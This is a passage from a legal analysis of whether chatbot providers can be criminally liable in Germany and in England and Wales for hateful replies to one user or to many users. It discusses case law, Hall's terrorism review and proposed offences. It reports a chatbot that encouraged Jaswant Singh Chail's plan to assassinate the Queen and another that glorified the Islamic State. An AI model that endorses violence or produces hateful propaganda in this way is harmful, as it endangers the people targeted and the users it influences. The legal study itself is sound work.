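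The result follows fairly naturally from the pub landlord's case. The members of a closed group are a limited circle. Any of them could have forwarded a picture, but the higher courts had already rejected that abstract risk as a basis for conviction. The decision also suggests that a chat does not become public merely because it has more than a handful of members. It is harder to say when a group becomes so large or loosely connected that its members can no longer rely on one another to keep its contents private.

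Bavarian investigators took a stricter view of another chat. According to a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2022), police examining a suspect's phone for child abuse images found that he belonged to several far-right WhatsApp groups, one of which had many members. They then opened many proceedings over the "publication" of far-right content. This shows that the police did not regard membership of a chat group as an automatic protection, though an investigation does not settle the law.

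A WhatsApp status update is easier to treat as dissemination than a message to a group with a shared purpose, because it goes to the user's contacts generally. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports a German case about an 80-second video posted as a status update. The video opened with people reading or on the beach, then showed clips of Hitler and swastikas with a caption about fighting "Jewish tyranny". The court held that a status update could amount to dissemination.

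Critics of the Frankfurt decision can fairly object that it lets police officers share with colleagues what they could not lawfully print on a leaflet, even though officers have power over the people they mock. According to a quotation in Aussiedlerbote, the case raised "serious doubts about loyalty to the constitution". Disciplinary law is one answer, because an employer can act on such doubts without proving dissemination. *Chatgruppen und öffentlicher Dienst*, a book by Krebs, Nitschke and other lecturers at police and public administration colleges, covers both the disciplinary and criminal sides of such cases.

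Others want to change the criminal law. The governing parties' 2025 coalition agreement raised the possibility of a special offence for officials and soldiers who share antisemitic or extremist agitation in closed chats connected with their work. Such an offence would not affect a chatbot provider. Hoven and Witting (2024), in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, propose a broader reform of paragraphs 1 and 2, based on an empirical study of prosecutions that found considerable practical problems in dealing with antisemitic agitation. But much of the reform debate is about speech in the street. Hoven (2025), in *Antisemitische Äußerungen als Gegenstand des Strafrechts*, uses the examples of the "unvaccinated" stars worn at pandemic protests and the slogans at anti-Israel rallies after October 2023.

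### Variant A: one adult user

No German court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's reply to one user falls within section 130. Under existing case law, Variant A normally fails. The provider has not disseminated the passage, because it went to one identified account and nothing indicates that the user will pass it on. The prosecution had a stronger argument in nearly every respect in the pub landlord's case, where a committed activist chose the material himself, brought it to a man who had not asked for it, and could at least hope that the customers would see it.

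The provider also hasn't made the passage available to the public, because nobody else can open this user's conversation. A prosecutor could reply that anyone who typed the same prompt would get much the same answer. That argument is about what other people could get in their own conversations, so it belongs with Variant B.

The answer for incitement under paragraph 1 is a little less certain, because that offence has no fixed minimum audience. In an extreme case, a court might find that a passage urging a visibly unstable user to attack a mosque was suited to disturbing the public peace, even if she was its only reader. The test passage urges hatred rather than a particular attack, and its reader is an ordinary user who asked for it and will keep it to herself. This is much closer to the letter to a discreet friend than to the letter to a newspaper.

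### Variant B: many users who ask separately

Variant B is harder because the activist with the leaflets also reaches people one at a time. A prosecutor would argue that the provider does the same on a far larger scale. Unlike the members of the Frankfurt chats, who were a limited group, a provider's users are strangers and may number in the millions. If the test for dissemination is a large circle of readers whom the sender cannot control, these users seem to meet it.

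The prosecutor could also cite a 2001 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice gave "disseminate" a special meaning for the internet. The case concerned child abuse images, and the court held that a file is disseminated once it reaches a user's computer, even if only in its temporary memory. Critics objected that this blurred the line between disseminating something and making it available. But the decision concerned files that somebody had already put online for others to download, so the court did not have to consider text that is generated only when one person asks for it.

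It therefore matters whether similar replies are the same content. The old word "writing" suggested copies of a particular document. "Content" could more easily include one message expressed in different words, so a thousand versions of the same conspiracy theory might count together. But section 11(3) was meant to stop the law depending on physical storage media, not to combine separate texts, and a criminal court should be cautious about using it to combine them.

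The strongest case would be a chatbot that an extremist group had instructed to spread hatred, like the one in the Canadian section. A court could reasonably hold that the group had made the content available to the public even before any user typed a question, because making content available requires only that people have the opportunity to read it.

An ordinary provider has not prepared a hateful message for anyone. A Munich court's ruling on song lyrics shows that German judges can treat a chatbot's output as available to the public in copyright law, but section 130 is a criminal provision with a different purpose. Variant B is a much closer case than Variant A, but it probably also fails unless the provider knows that its system regularly produces hateful replies and accepts this.

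### When the user is under 18

If the user in Variant A is 16 instead of an adult, the offence of supplying hateful content to a minor can cover a single reply, even if she asked for it. The law also punishes attempts.

The dispute would then be about the provider's intent. Section 130 requires intent, but conditional intent is enough, which means recognising that something may happen and accepting it. A provider that admits 13-year-olds can hardly claim to be unaware that minors use its service. If it restricts the service to adults but only asks users to tick a box confirming their age, a prosecutor could argue that it knew the restriction did not work. The provider must also have accepted that its chatbot might give minors content of this kind.

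The provider might also face liability under the Youth Protection Act. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) note in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* that the act punishes making certain harmful media available to minors, and that it is unsettled whether releasing a model to the general public is enough to count as this.

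### When the user plans to publish

An adult user can commit an offence before anyone else sees the reply. The preparatory offence covers producing, obtaining, supplying or stocking hateful content in order to disseminate it, make it available to the public or give it to a minor. According to an older English translation in a database run by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), it also covers doing so to enable someone else to use the content in these ways.

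Under this wording, a user who asks for the passage because she wants to print it on 500 leaflets probably commits the offence when the reply appears. Whether she or the provider counts as the author matters little, because she has produced the content if the chatbot is her writing tool and obtained it if the provider wrote it. Posting the passage afterwards would be a further act of dissemination.

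This case differs from Variant A in her purpose, which her prompt may prove. A request for "a leaflet for Saturday's march" is strong evidence of a plan to publish, but a request for a villain's speech in a novel is not. The code also exempts content that serves art, research, teaching or reporting. If she only wants to send the passage to one trusted adult friend, she does not intend dissemination, so the preparatory offence does not apply. It also does not apply if the chatbot refuses, because German law does not punish an attempt to commit this offence.

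The same prompt could also change the provider's position. Chain distribution covers a sender who gives content to one person expecting her to spread it, and a user who announces the march supplies the specific evidence that was missing in the pub landlord's case. But normally only the software processes her prompt. Unless someone at the provider knew of such requests and accepted them, no person had the expectation that chain distribution requires.

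### What the provider has to intend

The 2026 paper by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is the closest German analysis of this problem, although it concerns child abuse images under section 184b of the code rather than hate speech. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars independently assessed hypothetical cases devised by computer scientists, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They concluded that the user who generates the images is normally the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model may be liable for aiding the user, but only if that person acts with at least conditional intent. A company cannot commit a crime under German law.

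Several of their conclusions apply sensibly to hateful text:

- Up-to-date safeguards make a conviction for aiding unlikely if they reduce the risk of misuse to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated safeguards can suggest that the provider accepted the risk.
- A provider that hosts its model must keep those safeguards current, because each new request counts as a new moment of access.
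- A ban in the terms of use gives no immunity, and a prosecutor can even cite it as evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse.
- A feature for sharing results increases the risk if the provider knows that users share illegal material through it.

Generating a realistic child abuse image is a crime even if the user never shows it to anyone, so there is always an offence for the provider to aid. But an ordinary user who privately generates a hateful passage commits no offence under section 130, and German law does not punish aiding conduct that is not an offence. The paper's discussion of drawings and other unrealistic images is therefore a better comparison. A user who generates those also commits no offence without an intention to disseminate them, and the provider usually cannot tell which users have that intention.

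The provider's risk of liability for aiding hate speech depends largely on users who plan to publish. If the provider learns that an extremist network is using its chatbot to write leaflets and does nothing, a prosecutor has a main offence and evidence of intent. If it knows only that some users might do this, its safeguards become the main evidence of whether it accepted the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI in Germany, so their conclusions remain untested even for child abuse images.

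Many providers are also based abroad. In *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2000), the Federal Court of Justice applied section 130 to an Australian who had put Holocaust denial on a foreign server accessible from Germany. It held that the offence took effect in Germany because the material was specifically suited to disturbing the peace there. In 2016 another panel of the court rejected that reasoning. Parliament later extended German law to some dissemination from abroad, but only if the offender is a German national or has a livelihood based in Germany, according to the translation on Gesetze im Internet, the government's website for federal law.

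The dissemination offence may therefore not apply to an American executive even if a chatbot's replies count as public. Aiding is different, because German law treats it as committed both where the helper acts and where the main offence takes place. If a user in Berlin generates leaflets she intends to distribute, Germany could, at least in theory, prosecute a provider's manager in California who knowingly helped her.

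## England and Wales: written material and the public

In England and Wales, whether a private reply is criminal could depend on which offence the prosecutor charges. If the provider "publishes or distributes" the passage, it commits an offence only if the passage goes to the public or a section of the public. If it "displays" the passage or "uses" the words, the offence does not require them to reach the public, and the main protection for private speech is an exception for people's homes. Both offences are in Part III of the Public Order Act 1986, which Parliament passed long before chatbots could write such material on request.

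### The offences in Part III

Parliament first made incitement to racial hatred a crime in 1965. *Laws Against Incitement to Racial Hatred in the United Kingdom* (Twomey, 1994) explains that the prosecution then had to prove both that the accused intended to stir up hatred and that the words were likely to do so. Parliament dropped the intention requirement in 1976 because propagandists had learned to write in moderate language and deny any wish to stir up hatred. The 1986 Act restored intention as an alternative to likelihood, because people had been sending racist material to MPs and clergymen, and prosecutors had found it hard to show that such readers were likely to start hating anyone.

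*Part III Racial Hatred* now contains six offences, three of which matter most for text on a screen:

- Section 18 covers a person who uses threatening, abusive or insulting words or behaviour, or displays written material of that kind. It applies in private places as well as public ones. But there is no offence if the person is inside a dwelling and only people in that or another dwelling hear the words or see the material.
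- Section 19 covers publishing or distributing such material to the public or a section of the public.
- Section 23 covers possessing it with a view to its display, publication or distribution, whether by the possessor or by someone else.

All three offences require either that the person intends to stir up racial hatred or that, in the circumstances, such hatred is likely to be stirred up. The maximum sentence is seven years. A company can commit these offences, unlike in Germany. A director who consents to or connives at the company's offence is also guilty.

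Any prosecution for stirring up hatred, including a first case against a chatbot provider, would need the consent of the Attorney General, the minister who is the government's chief legal adviser. In most years fewer than ten people are prosecuted for stirring up hatred, according to the Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform.

Part 3A of the Act contains parallel offences for hatred based on religion and sexual orientation. The religious offence in *Publishing or distributing written material* (2007) has the same audience requirement as section 19, in the same words, and the offence parallel to section 18 has the same exception for dwellings. But the Part 3A offences are narrower, because the material must be threatening, not just abusive or insulting, and the accused must intend to stir up hatred. *Offences against public order* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) traces these limits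 on the religious offences to House of Lords amendments that followed heavy criticism of the original bill.

A provider that did not intend to stir up hatred commits no offence under Part 3A, however many people read the reply. It risks liability without intention only for racial hatred, which includes hatred of Jews and Sikhs because the law treats both as ethnic groups. Other laws, including those on terrorism and offensive communications, can apply to a message with one recipient, but they do not change the meaning of "the public" in Part III.

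### Leaflets at an MP's house

*Sir Elwyn Strikes Again*, a column in *The Spectator* (Watkins, 1966), describes the incident that led to *R v Britton*. One evening in July, Christopher Britton, a 17-year-old labourer, threw a beer bottle with a leaflet wrapped round it at the door of Sydney Bidwell, the Labour MP for Southall, and broke two panes of glass. Bidwell chased and caught him. Another leaflet was gummed to the door, and several more lay in the porch. They read "Blacks not wanted here" and came from a far-right group, the Greater Britain Movement.

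The police first charged Britton only with damaging property. The Director of Public Prosecutions then added a charge of incitement under the Race Relations Act 1965, with the Attorney General's consent. Britton's lawyer argued that the leaflet was not inflammatory, least of all to Bidwell. The jury convicted, and the judge sent Britton for an indefinite period to borstal, a form of detention for young offenders. Watkins called the case a "smelly little prosecution".

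Britton won his appeal on 19 December 1966 (Walter, 1967, *Portrait of the Week*, a letter to the same magazine). According to Twomey, the appeal depended on the meaning of "distribution". Lawyers generally take the case to mean that leaving leaflets for the members of one household is not distribution to a section of the public. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, also observed that Britton had wanted to persuade the MP to oppose further immigration, which was not the same as intending to stir up hatred.

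The House of Lords later took a similar view of households in a case about racial discrimination, not hate speech. In *Applin v Race Relations Board* (1974), a couple cared for children sent by a local authority, and two men tried to stop them from taking in black children. The court had to decide whether the couple provided services to a section of the public. The majority considered that the members of a household were not themselves a section of the public.

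*Britton* is useful to a chatbot provider because more than one person could have read the leaflets. Anyone living in the house could have picked one up, and a postman could have read the one on the door. The decision suggests that delivering material to one home does not become distribution to the public just because a few other people might read it.

Today, however, a prosecutor could charge Britton under section 18 with displaying the leaflet on the door. He was outside the house, so the dwelling exception would not protect him, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that a household was a section of the public. Lord Parker's doubt about his intention would remain, as would the question whether the leaflet was likely to stir up hatred.

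### A website and one police officer

The website in *R v Sheppard and Whittle* had a potentially very large audience, but its actual audience was hard to prove. According to 5RB's *R v Sheppard & Whittle* (2010), a case note from a media law chambers, Whittle wrote racially inflammatory material, and Sheppard edited it and uploaded it to the site. The server was in California, but people in Britain could open the site. The men also distributed some of the material in print. Both appealed against their convictions for possessing, publishing and distributing it.

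The men argued first that only a court where the server was located could try the case. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a substantial measure of the activity had taken place in England and Wales. The men had written, edited, uploaded and controlled the material there and aimed it mainly at the British public, and the server was just one stage in its transmission.

They next argued that text on the internet was not "written material". The Act defines the term to include "any sign or other visible representation", which the court considered wide enough to cover articles in electronic form. A chatbot's reply on a screen should qualify for the same reason.

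The men's more important argument here was that there were too few proven readers to make up a section of the public. They relied on libel law, which requires a statement to reach somebody other than its target, but the court called this comparison irrelevant. As Ormerod and Laird summarise the ruling, the prosecution had to show that people in general could open the material, or that the men had offered it to the public. One witness could prove that, and in this case the witness was a police officer.

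### Publishing a reply to one user

Under section 19, Variant A looks more like *Britton* than *Sheppard*, because if the members of one household are not a section of the public, neither is one woman reading at home.

A prosecutor would reply that *Sheppard* makes the number of readers irrelevant once something is on offer to the public, and that anybody can open an account with the chatbot. But the police officer in *Sheppard* opened pages that were already accessible to everyone. In Variant A, the passage does not exist until the user asks for it, and nobody else can open it afterwards. The provider is closer to a ghostwriter who produces a racist pamphlet on commission, and so offers the public only his services, than to a bookseller, who offers the pamphlet to every customer in the shop even if he sells only one copy.

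A police officer could type the user's prompt into his own account. If he received a similar passage, this would show what the system tends to produce, but not that he could have read the passage she received. Variant A therefore probably falls outside section 19.

*Britton* is less helpful to the provider in Variant B, because separate delivery is not enough to make a publication private. If Britton had left a leaflet at every house in Southall, a court could hardly have denied that the leaflets had gone to the public, even though each household would have received its copy separately.

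The provider could rely instead on the words "written material". In the Southall example, every household gets the same leaflet, whereas in Variant B each user gets a different text that no one else reads. German law punishes the dissemination of "content", which might include one message in many wordings. The English term suggests something more specific that a jury can examine. A court could reasonably treat nearly identical replies as copies of the same material, but it would stretch the Act by combining a thousand passages that share only a theme.

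This could change if the provider, to save computing costs, stored an answer and showed the same text to everyone who later asked a similar question. Anyone could then obtain that passage by asking, much as anyone could open Sheppard's pages. An extremist group whose chatbot delivered prepared passages would be in the same position, and its instructions to the chatbot would also help prove intention. If the group's chatbot composed new text each time, the prosecutor would again have to explain which material the group had published.

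Even if a reply counts as published, the provider may have a defence under section 19 if it did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the material contained. That defence becomes harder to prove after many users complain about similar answers. However, the Act refers to "the material", so it is unclear whether knowing that some replies are racist gives the provider reason to suspect a particular one.

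A foreign provider would also dispute whether an English court could try the case. Almost everything in *Sheppard* had happened in England, whereas with a Californian company, only the user, her prompt and her screen might be in England. Ormerod and Laird set out three theories that the court mentioned without choosing between them: jurisdiction could depend on where the server is, where people can download the material, or which country the publisher targets. The second would favour the prosecutor, while the third would require evidence that the provider had directed its service at people in England and Wales, for example by advertising there.

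### The dwelling exception and the data centre

Section 18 is a more serious difficulty for the provider because it does not require the material to reach the public. Suppose the provider "displays" the passage on the user's screen. The section's exception for dwellings covers only material displayed "by a person inside a dwelling", and the provider's servers are in a data centre and its staff are in offices. Read literally, the exception does not protect the provider, even though the only reader is at home and asked for the text.

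That result may not be a drafting accident. The exception also does not protect a man who telephones a friend at home from his office and makes racist remarks, because both speaker and listener must be in a dwelling. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, points out that the exception protects a meeting in a large private house but not a private conversation in a family car. Parliament defined the exception by place, so a court could not simply treat it as meant for every private exchange.

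The court could more convincingly hold that sending a reply is not a display. People ordinarily speak of displaying a poster or a banner, but of sending an email. Section 23 lists "displayed, published, distributed", which suggests that these are different acts. If sending text to a screen were a display, emailing one friend from an office could be an offence under section 18, and section 19's requirement of a public would rarely matter for electronic text. The more sensible conclusion is that Parliament dealt with sending text in section 19 and chose to require a public there.

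Alternatively, the court could accept that the reply is displayed but treat the user as the person displaying it, because she opens the page on her own device. The exception would then apply, since she is inside a dwelling and nobody outside sees the screen. A difficulty is that the provider's software generated the words and put them on the screen. This reading is most plausible if the chatbot is seen as the user's writing tool rather than the provider's means of communicating with her.

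A provider could face more legal risk when its chatbot speaks a passage than when it types the same passage. If the chatbot reads the passage aloud, the prosecutor can say that the provider "uses words", which is a more natural description than saying that it displays a typed answer. Section 19 does not cover speech. Section 21 covers playing a recording and, like section 19, applies only if the audience is the public or a section of it, so the provider could argue that Parliament wanted the same limit for sound. But a recording is something from which sounds can be reproduced, and a voice generated as the user listens may not meet that definition.

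The Act's purpose gives some support to a narrow reading. The long title of the *Public Order Act 1986* lists "to control the stirring up of racial hatred" among its aims, along with controlling processions and assemblies. Twomey reports that in 1985 the government rejected proposals to punish the expression of racist views as such and said that the offence should remain based on public order. One person reading a reply at home poses little risk of public disorder. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires courts, as far as possible, to interpret legislation compatibly with the rights to privacy and free expression.

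The purpose of the offence cannot by itself determine whether a private chatbot reply counts as public. Parliament deliberately extended the offence to private places in 1986, and someone who begins to hate a minority after reading a passage alone may still act on that hatred.

A prosecutor who overcame these objections would still have to prove that the provider intended to stir up hatred or that hatred was likely to be stirred up. A user who requests a racist passage may already hold racist views. Twomey describes the trial of John Read, a far-right leader, over a speech to his own supporters. The judge in that trial said there was no evidence that Read intended to stir up hatred among them. A user who asks out of curiosity may be easier to influence, but then the prosecutor would need evidence about the user as well as the passage.

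If the provider did not intend to stir up hatred, section 18(5) also protects it unless it intended the words to be threatening, abusive or insulting or was aware that they might be. Ormerod and Laird explain that the prosecution must prove this intention or awareness, while under section 19 the accused must prove a lack of awareness. The awareness requirement is not very demanding. In *Kendall v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a case about posters under section 5 of the same Act, the court held that awareness that the posters might be threatening, abusive or insulting was enough. But a person who puts up a poster has normally seen it, whereas a provider that knows its chatbot sometimes produces racist abuse has probably not seen the reply in question. A court should therefore hesitate to treat knowledge of that general risk as awareness that particular words might be threatening, abusive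 or insulting.

Variant B makes less difference under section 18 than under section 19. Section 18 does not require a public audience, so the prosecutor can treat each reply as a separate possible offence and does not have to add the readers together. The number of replies matters mainly as evidence, because a provider that has reviewed hundreds of similar passages can hardly deny knowing that the next one might be abusive.

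For typed text, both variants probably fall outside section 18 because sending a reply is not naturally a display. The dwelling exception gives the provider little protection.

The Law Commission has recommended a better exception, which would protect private conversations wherever they take place, including in a car or a private family WhatsApp group. It had originally wanted to remove the protection for dwellings, but an "overwhelming majority" of the 1,569 people and organisations that responded to its consultation opposed this, according to the Law Gazette. The recommended exception would move English law towards Canada's, and a provider could argue that an exchange with a chatbot is a private conversation. However, the Act still contains the dwelling exception for England and Wales, although Scotland has abolished it.

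The commission also recommended that, where the accused did not intend to stir up hatred, the prosecution should have to prove that the accused knew or ought to have known that hatred was likely, and that the words were threatening or abusive. This would help a provider surprised by one strange answer, but might not help one that ignored repeated warnings.

### Saving a reply

Section 23 can apply before anyone else sees the passage. If the user saves it as a file or takes a screenshot, she possesses it. Possession is a little less clear if the reply remains only in her chat history, because the copy is on the provider's server. Possession in criminal law generally requires knowledge and control, and she may have enough of both if she can reopen the conversation and copy the text whenever she likes.

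Keeping the passage is an offence only if the user has it with a view to its display, publication or distribution, and racial hatred is the intended or likely result. A user who saves the passage to study or reread it does not meet the first condition. If she saves it to print leaflets for a march, she can commit the offence before printing any. Under the Act, the court must consider the use that she has in view or that it can reasonably infer. Her prompt, a leaflet design or an order to a printer could be evidence of that use. She could hardly claim to be unaware of the content after asking for it and reading it.

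Planning to send the passage to one friend is different, because after *Britton* that is unlikely to count as distribution to the public. But "displayed" is not limited to display to the public, so a plan to pin the passage to a staff noticeboard could be enough. On a literal reading, a plan to show it to a friend in her own living room could also be enough, because section 23 does not repeat the dwelling exception. Section 18 would exempt the showing itself, so a court would probably refuse to punish her for preparing to do something lawful.

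The provider may also possess the passage, because many chatbot services store conversations. It normally keeps them so that users can return to them, or for security or training, rather than to publish them. Storing thousands of similar replies, as in Variant B, does not create a plan to publish them. If the provider kept a passage to show to anyone who asked a particular question, its purpose would be much closer to publication.

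Section 23 gives a court another reason to interpret "display" narrowly. If showing a user a reply each time she opened the conversation counted as display, the provider would be storing her chat history with a view to display. Ordinary storage could then satisfy that part of the possession offence, even if only the user would ever see the text.

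## The British terrorism reviewer on private chatbot conversations

The most detailed official British analysis of private chatbot conversations concerns terrorism, not hate speech. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026 and reported to Parliament each year on how the terrorism laws were working. His report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) examines seven kinds of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI and concludes that radicalisation by chatbots is the most difficult problem.

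Sims recounts in *Radicalisation threat posed by AI chatbots must be countered* that Hall had already tried some chatbots while posing as an ordinary member of the public, and that one "did not stint in its glorification of the Islamic State". Because the chatbot was not human, nobody had committed a crime. In his 2025 report, Hall explains this gap in the law largely in terms of who is speaking to whom.

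### The closed loop and the public platform

Hall distinguishes two scenarios. In scenario A, the closed loop, one person talks to a chatbot and nobody passes the content on. In scenario B, the chatbot operates on a platform such as X or Telegram, where many users can see what it writes. Scenario A matches Variant A of the test exchange, but scenario B matches Variant E, in which the chatbot answers in public, as Grok does on X. Hall has no separate scenario for Variant B, in which many people each have a similar conversation alone with the chatbot.

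He tests both scenarios against what he calls the "documentary offences", which punish words and images:

| Offence | Conduct | Audience required |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 1 | Publishing a statement that encourages terrorism | Members of the public |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 | Disseminating a terrorist publication | One recipient can be enough |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 12(1) | Inviting support for a banned organisation | No proof of publication needed |
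| Terrorism Act 2000, section 12(1A) | Expressing a supportive opinion, reckless as to whether it will encourage support | No proof of publication needed |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 13 | Publishing an image that arouses suspicion of support | Publication |

According to Hall, a user in a closed loop commits none of these offences, however inflammatory her prompts are. Encouraging a chatbot to commit terrorism is not an offence. Because the exchange is between a human and a machine, nobody has published or disseminated anything to another person.

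Conversations that help someone carry out an attack are an exception. If the user asks for advice on driving a vehicle into people on a bridge, she may commit an offence by possessing the answer, even though nobody else reads it, because the danger lies in what she can do with the information.

On a public platform, a prosecutor might be able to show that the replies reached members of the public, depending on the number of users and the circumstances. Hall thinks the mental element is a greater difficulty, because a person who prompts a chatbot usually cannot predict its reply. It is therefore hard to prove that he understood the likely effect of a statement that did not yet exist. Under sections 12(1) and 12(1A), the prosecutor does not have to prove publication, but must still show that a defendant who did not know what the chatbot would say invited support or expressed an opinion through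 it. Section 13 is a little easier to use, and Hall gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that he loves Hamas and asks for the group's flag to show to his online friends.

Hall reaches the same conclusion about the people who create, train or distribute a chatbot. They are even further removed from the reply and do not know what users will ask. He also doubts that they are the publishers of what the system writes. The Serious Crime Act 2007, which punishes encouraging or assisting an offence, does not make them liable either, because the user in a closed loop commits no terrorism offence that they could encourage or assist. This is so even if a developer built the chatbot to radicalise lonely people.

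### If the provider is the speaker

Hall treats the user as the speaker and the chatbot as the listener. That makes sense when the question is whether the user has committed an offence by typing something, but the text that might radicalise her comes from the chatbot. If the provider is instead speaking to her through the chatbot, another human being has received the provider's message, and Hall can no longer say that the exchange involves only a human and a machine. Nor would it matter that nobody can unlawfully encourage a chatbot, because the provider would be encouraging the user.

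Hall accepts elsewhere that a person can reach a user through a chatbot. It is an offence to receive terrorist training from someone else, and he doubts that a user who teaches herself with a general chatbot has received training from anyone. But if a developer distributes a model adapted to teach terrorist methods, Hall considers the developer to have provided the training. If a developer can train a user through a chatbot, it is hard to see why the developer cannot also encourage her through one.

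The words "members of the public" would still protect the provider under section 1. The 2006 Act defines publishing as publishing to the public, or providing or using an electronic service that gives the public access to a statement. Only one user has access to a private reply. Hall warns that extending the offence to private communications "would have far-reaching and not necessarily desirable consequences". For example, an angry remark to a husband or a friend could become a terrorism offence.

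Section 2 gives the provider less protection. It covers giving someone a terrorist publication or transmitting its contents electronically, and the recipient need not be the public. Hall rules the section out for developers because he reads its provision on services that help people obtain publications as limited to publications that already exist. That reading of the provision is reasonable, but a provider that sends a reply is also transmitting text, and the Act defines a publication widely enough to include a temporary electronic record. A reply that encouraged terrorism could therefore fall under section 2 even if only one person received it.

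The provider would have a defence to a charge based on encouragement if the reply did not express the provider's views or have its endorsement, and if this was clear in the circumstances. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could often use this defence, but an extremist group that had instructed its chatbot to praise terrorist attacks could not.

Section 12 could also apply to a message that only one person receives. A court would have to find that the provider had invited support or expressed an opinion, and a company does not ordinarily hold an opinion merely because its software produced a sentence. The extremist group again has a weaker defence, since it would be expressing its own opinion through the chatbot.

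Hall's point about unpredictable output still matters for an ordinary provider, which does not know what its chatbot will write next. For some of these offences, however, recklessness is enough, so the defendant must be aware of a risk but need not know the exact words. Hall says that even a developer who trained a chatbot on terrorist propaganda will not know precisely what it will produce. That is true of the wording, but a developer who also tells the chatbot to win recruits surely knows what kind of thing it will say.

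Intent would also still be hard to prove. Terrorism law covers only a small part of extremist propaganda, and often does not cover pictures of atrocities. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer wanted the chatbot to produce material that the law covers. Hall thinks this would be "insuperably difficult", and treating the provider as the speaker would not make it much easier. An intention to stir up racial hatred is broader and should be easier to infer from a developer's instructions.

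The passage in the test exchange urges hatred, not terrorism, so these offences would not cover it anyway. For hate speech law, Hall's analysis gives good support to the view that a user publishes nothing by prompting a chatbot, but much weaker support to the view that the provider communicates nothing to her.

### An offence without an audience

Hall proposes borrowing from the law on hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program intending it to be used for hacking. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone used it. A similar offence for chatbots would not require a link between the developer and a particular user.

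He first considers an offence limited to terrorism. It would cover anyone who made, supplied or accessed an AI system intending it to generate statements that encourage terrorism or support a banned organisation. He rejects this as too broad, because it could apply to someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire, or to the creator of a popular general model. In English criminal law, a person may be taken to intend a result that he knows is virtually certain, and with millions of users it is virtually certain that somebody will obtain terrorist content.

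Hall therefore prefers to ask what somebody designed the program to do. But he foresees "immense difficulties" in proving that a chatbot's purpose was to produce the narrow kind of content that terrorism law prohibits. He concludes that it would be better to punish making a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality". This would also reserve the terrorist label for people who need the special restrictions that come with it.

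The proposed offence does not require publicity. An extremist group could commit it by building the chatbot, before anyone typed a question. An ordinary provider would not commit it in Variant A or B, however many hateful replies its system produced, because nobody had designed the system to stir up hatred. The system's purpose would distinguish these two cases more clearly than the size of the audience does.

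Purpose would sometimes be hard to prove. A developer who removes a model's safeguards and advertises it as uncensored can say he designed it for free discussion. Hall regards removing safeguards as too remote from terrorism unless the developer does it specifically to enable terrorist content, and a court would need to make a similar distinction for hatred. Hall also mentions reasonable excuse as a possible defence, which would help a researcher who builds a hateful chatbot to test a filter.

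The comparison with hacking tools is also imperfect, because a hacking program helps its user commit a crime, whereas a person who reads hateful text alone normally commits none. The proposed offence would therefore need a different justification, either that the chatbot's replies may turn the user against a minority or that she may later publish them. Hall has both dangers in mind, since he recommends the offence in his discussions of both propaganda and chatbot radicalisation.

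He is fairly cautious about whether Parliament should act. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he warned that criminal liability could scare talented developers away from Britain. But he thought that isolated people, including children, might be particularly vulnerable to such chatbots. A new law could also influence technology companies even if prosecutions were rare. He formally recommends only that a new offence based on race hatred "should be considered".

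The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied in December 2025 in *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (Home Office, 2025). She acknowledged practical difficulties in using terrorism law against AI developers and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the Home Office's work on AI legislation. She did not mention hatred or promise a new offence. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) planned a final annual report on the digital side of terrorism, which may cover chatbots again.

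### Persuasion in private

The argument that hateful words are more dangerous when they reach a larger audience is weaker if a chatbot can persuade people very effectively one at a time. Hall describes chatbots as "patient, always available, persuasive, friendly, suggestive" and says that talking to one can easily feel like talking to a friend or mentor.

His main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In October 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for treason. Chail had been talking to Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise" and that he was very well trained.

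The chatbot's only reader was a man ready to act, so the number of readers was a very poor measure of the danger. But Chail had poor mental health and had already announced his purpose when the chatbot approved of it, so the case does not establish that he would have stayed home without its encouragement. The case also did not involve hate speech, because the chatbot endorsed a plan to kill one person and did not attack a protected group. When Hall wrote his report, he knew of no other case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack.

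Hall also cites research on how persuasive AI can be. A 2023 study by Altay and colleagues found that information from a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, reported in 2024 that AI made people 87% more likely to change their minds than a human debater did. But persuading people to accept a vaccine is very different from persuading them to hate their neighbours, and we can't tell from either finding how many users a hateful chatbot would convert.

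The user in the test exchange also asked for the passage. Hall cites a 2024 study by Schumann and colleagues, which found that people who actively selected radicalising content showed significantly more support for violent extremism than people who only came across it. Users who seek out such content may be at particular risk. However, people who already hold extreme views are more likely to look for extreme material, so the finding does not show that the material changed their minds.

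This evidence weakens the argument that private speech is harmless, but it is not a good reason to abolish the publicity element for everyone. The element also keeps the police out of conversations between friends, which have not become more dangerous because software can be persuasive. The new risk comes from chatbots that can hold millions of private conversations at once. Hall's offence would cover only chatbots that somebody had designed to stir up hatred, and nobody appears to have designed Sarai to encourage an assassination. Regulation can require a provider to reduce such risks without proof that it intended harm.

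### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- Users can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
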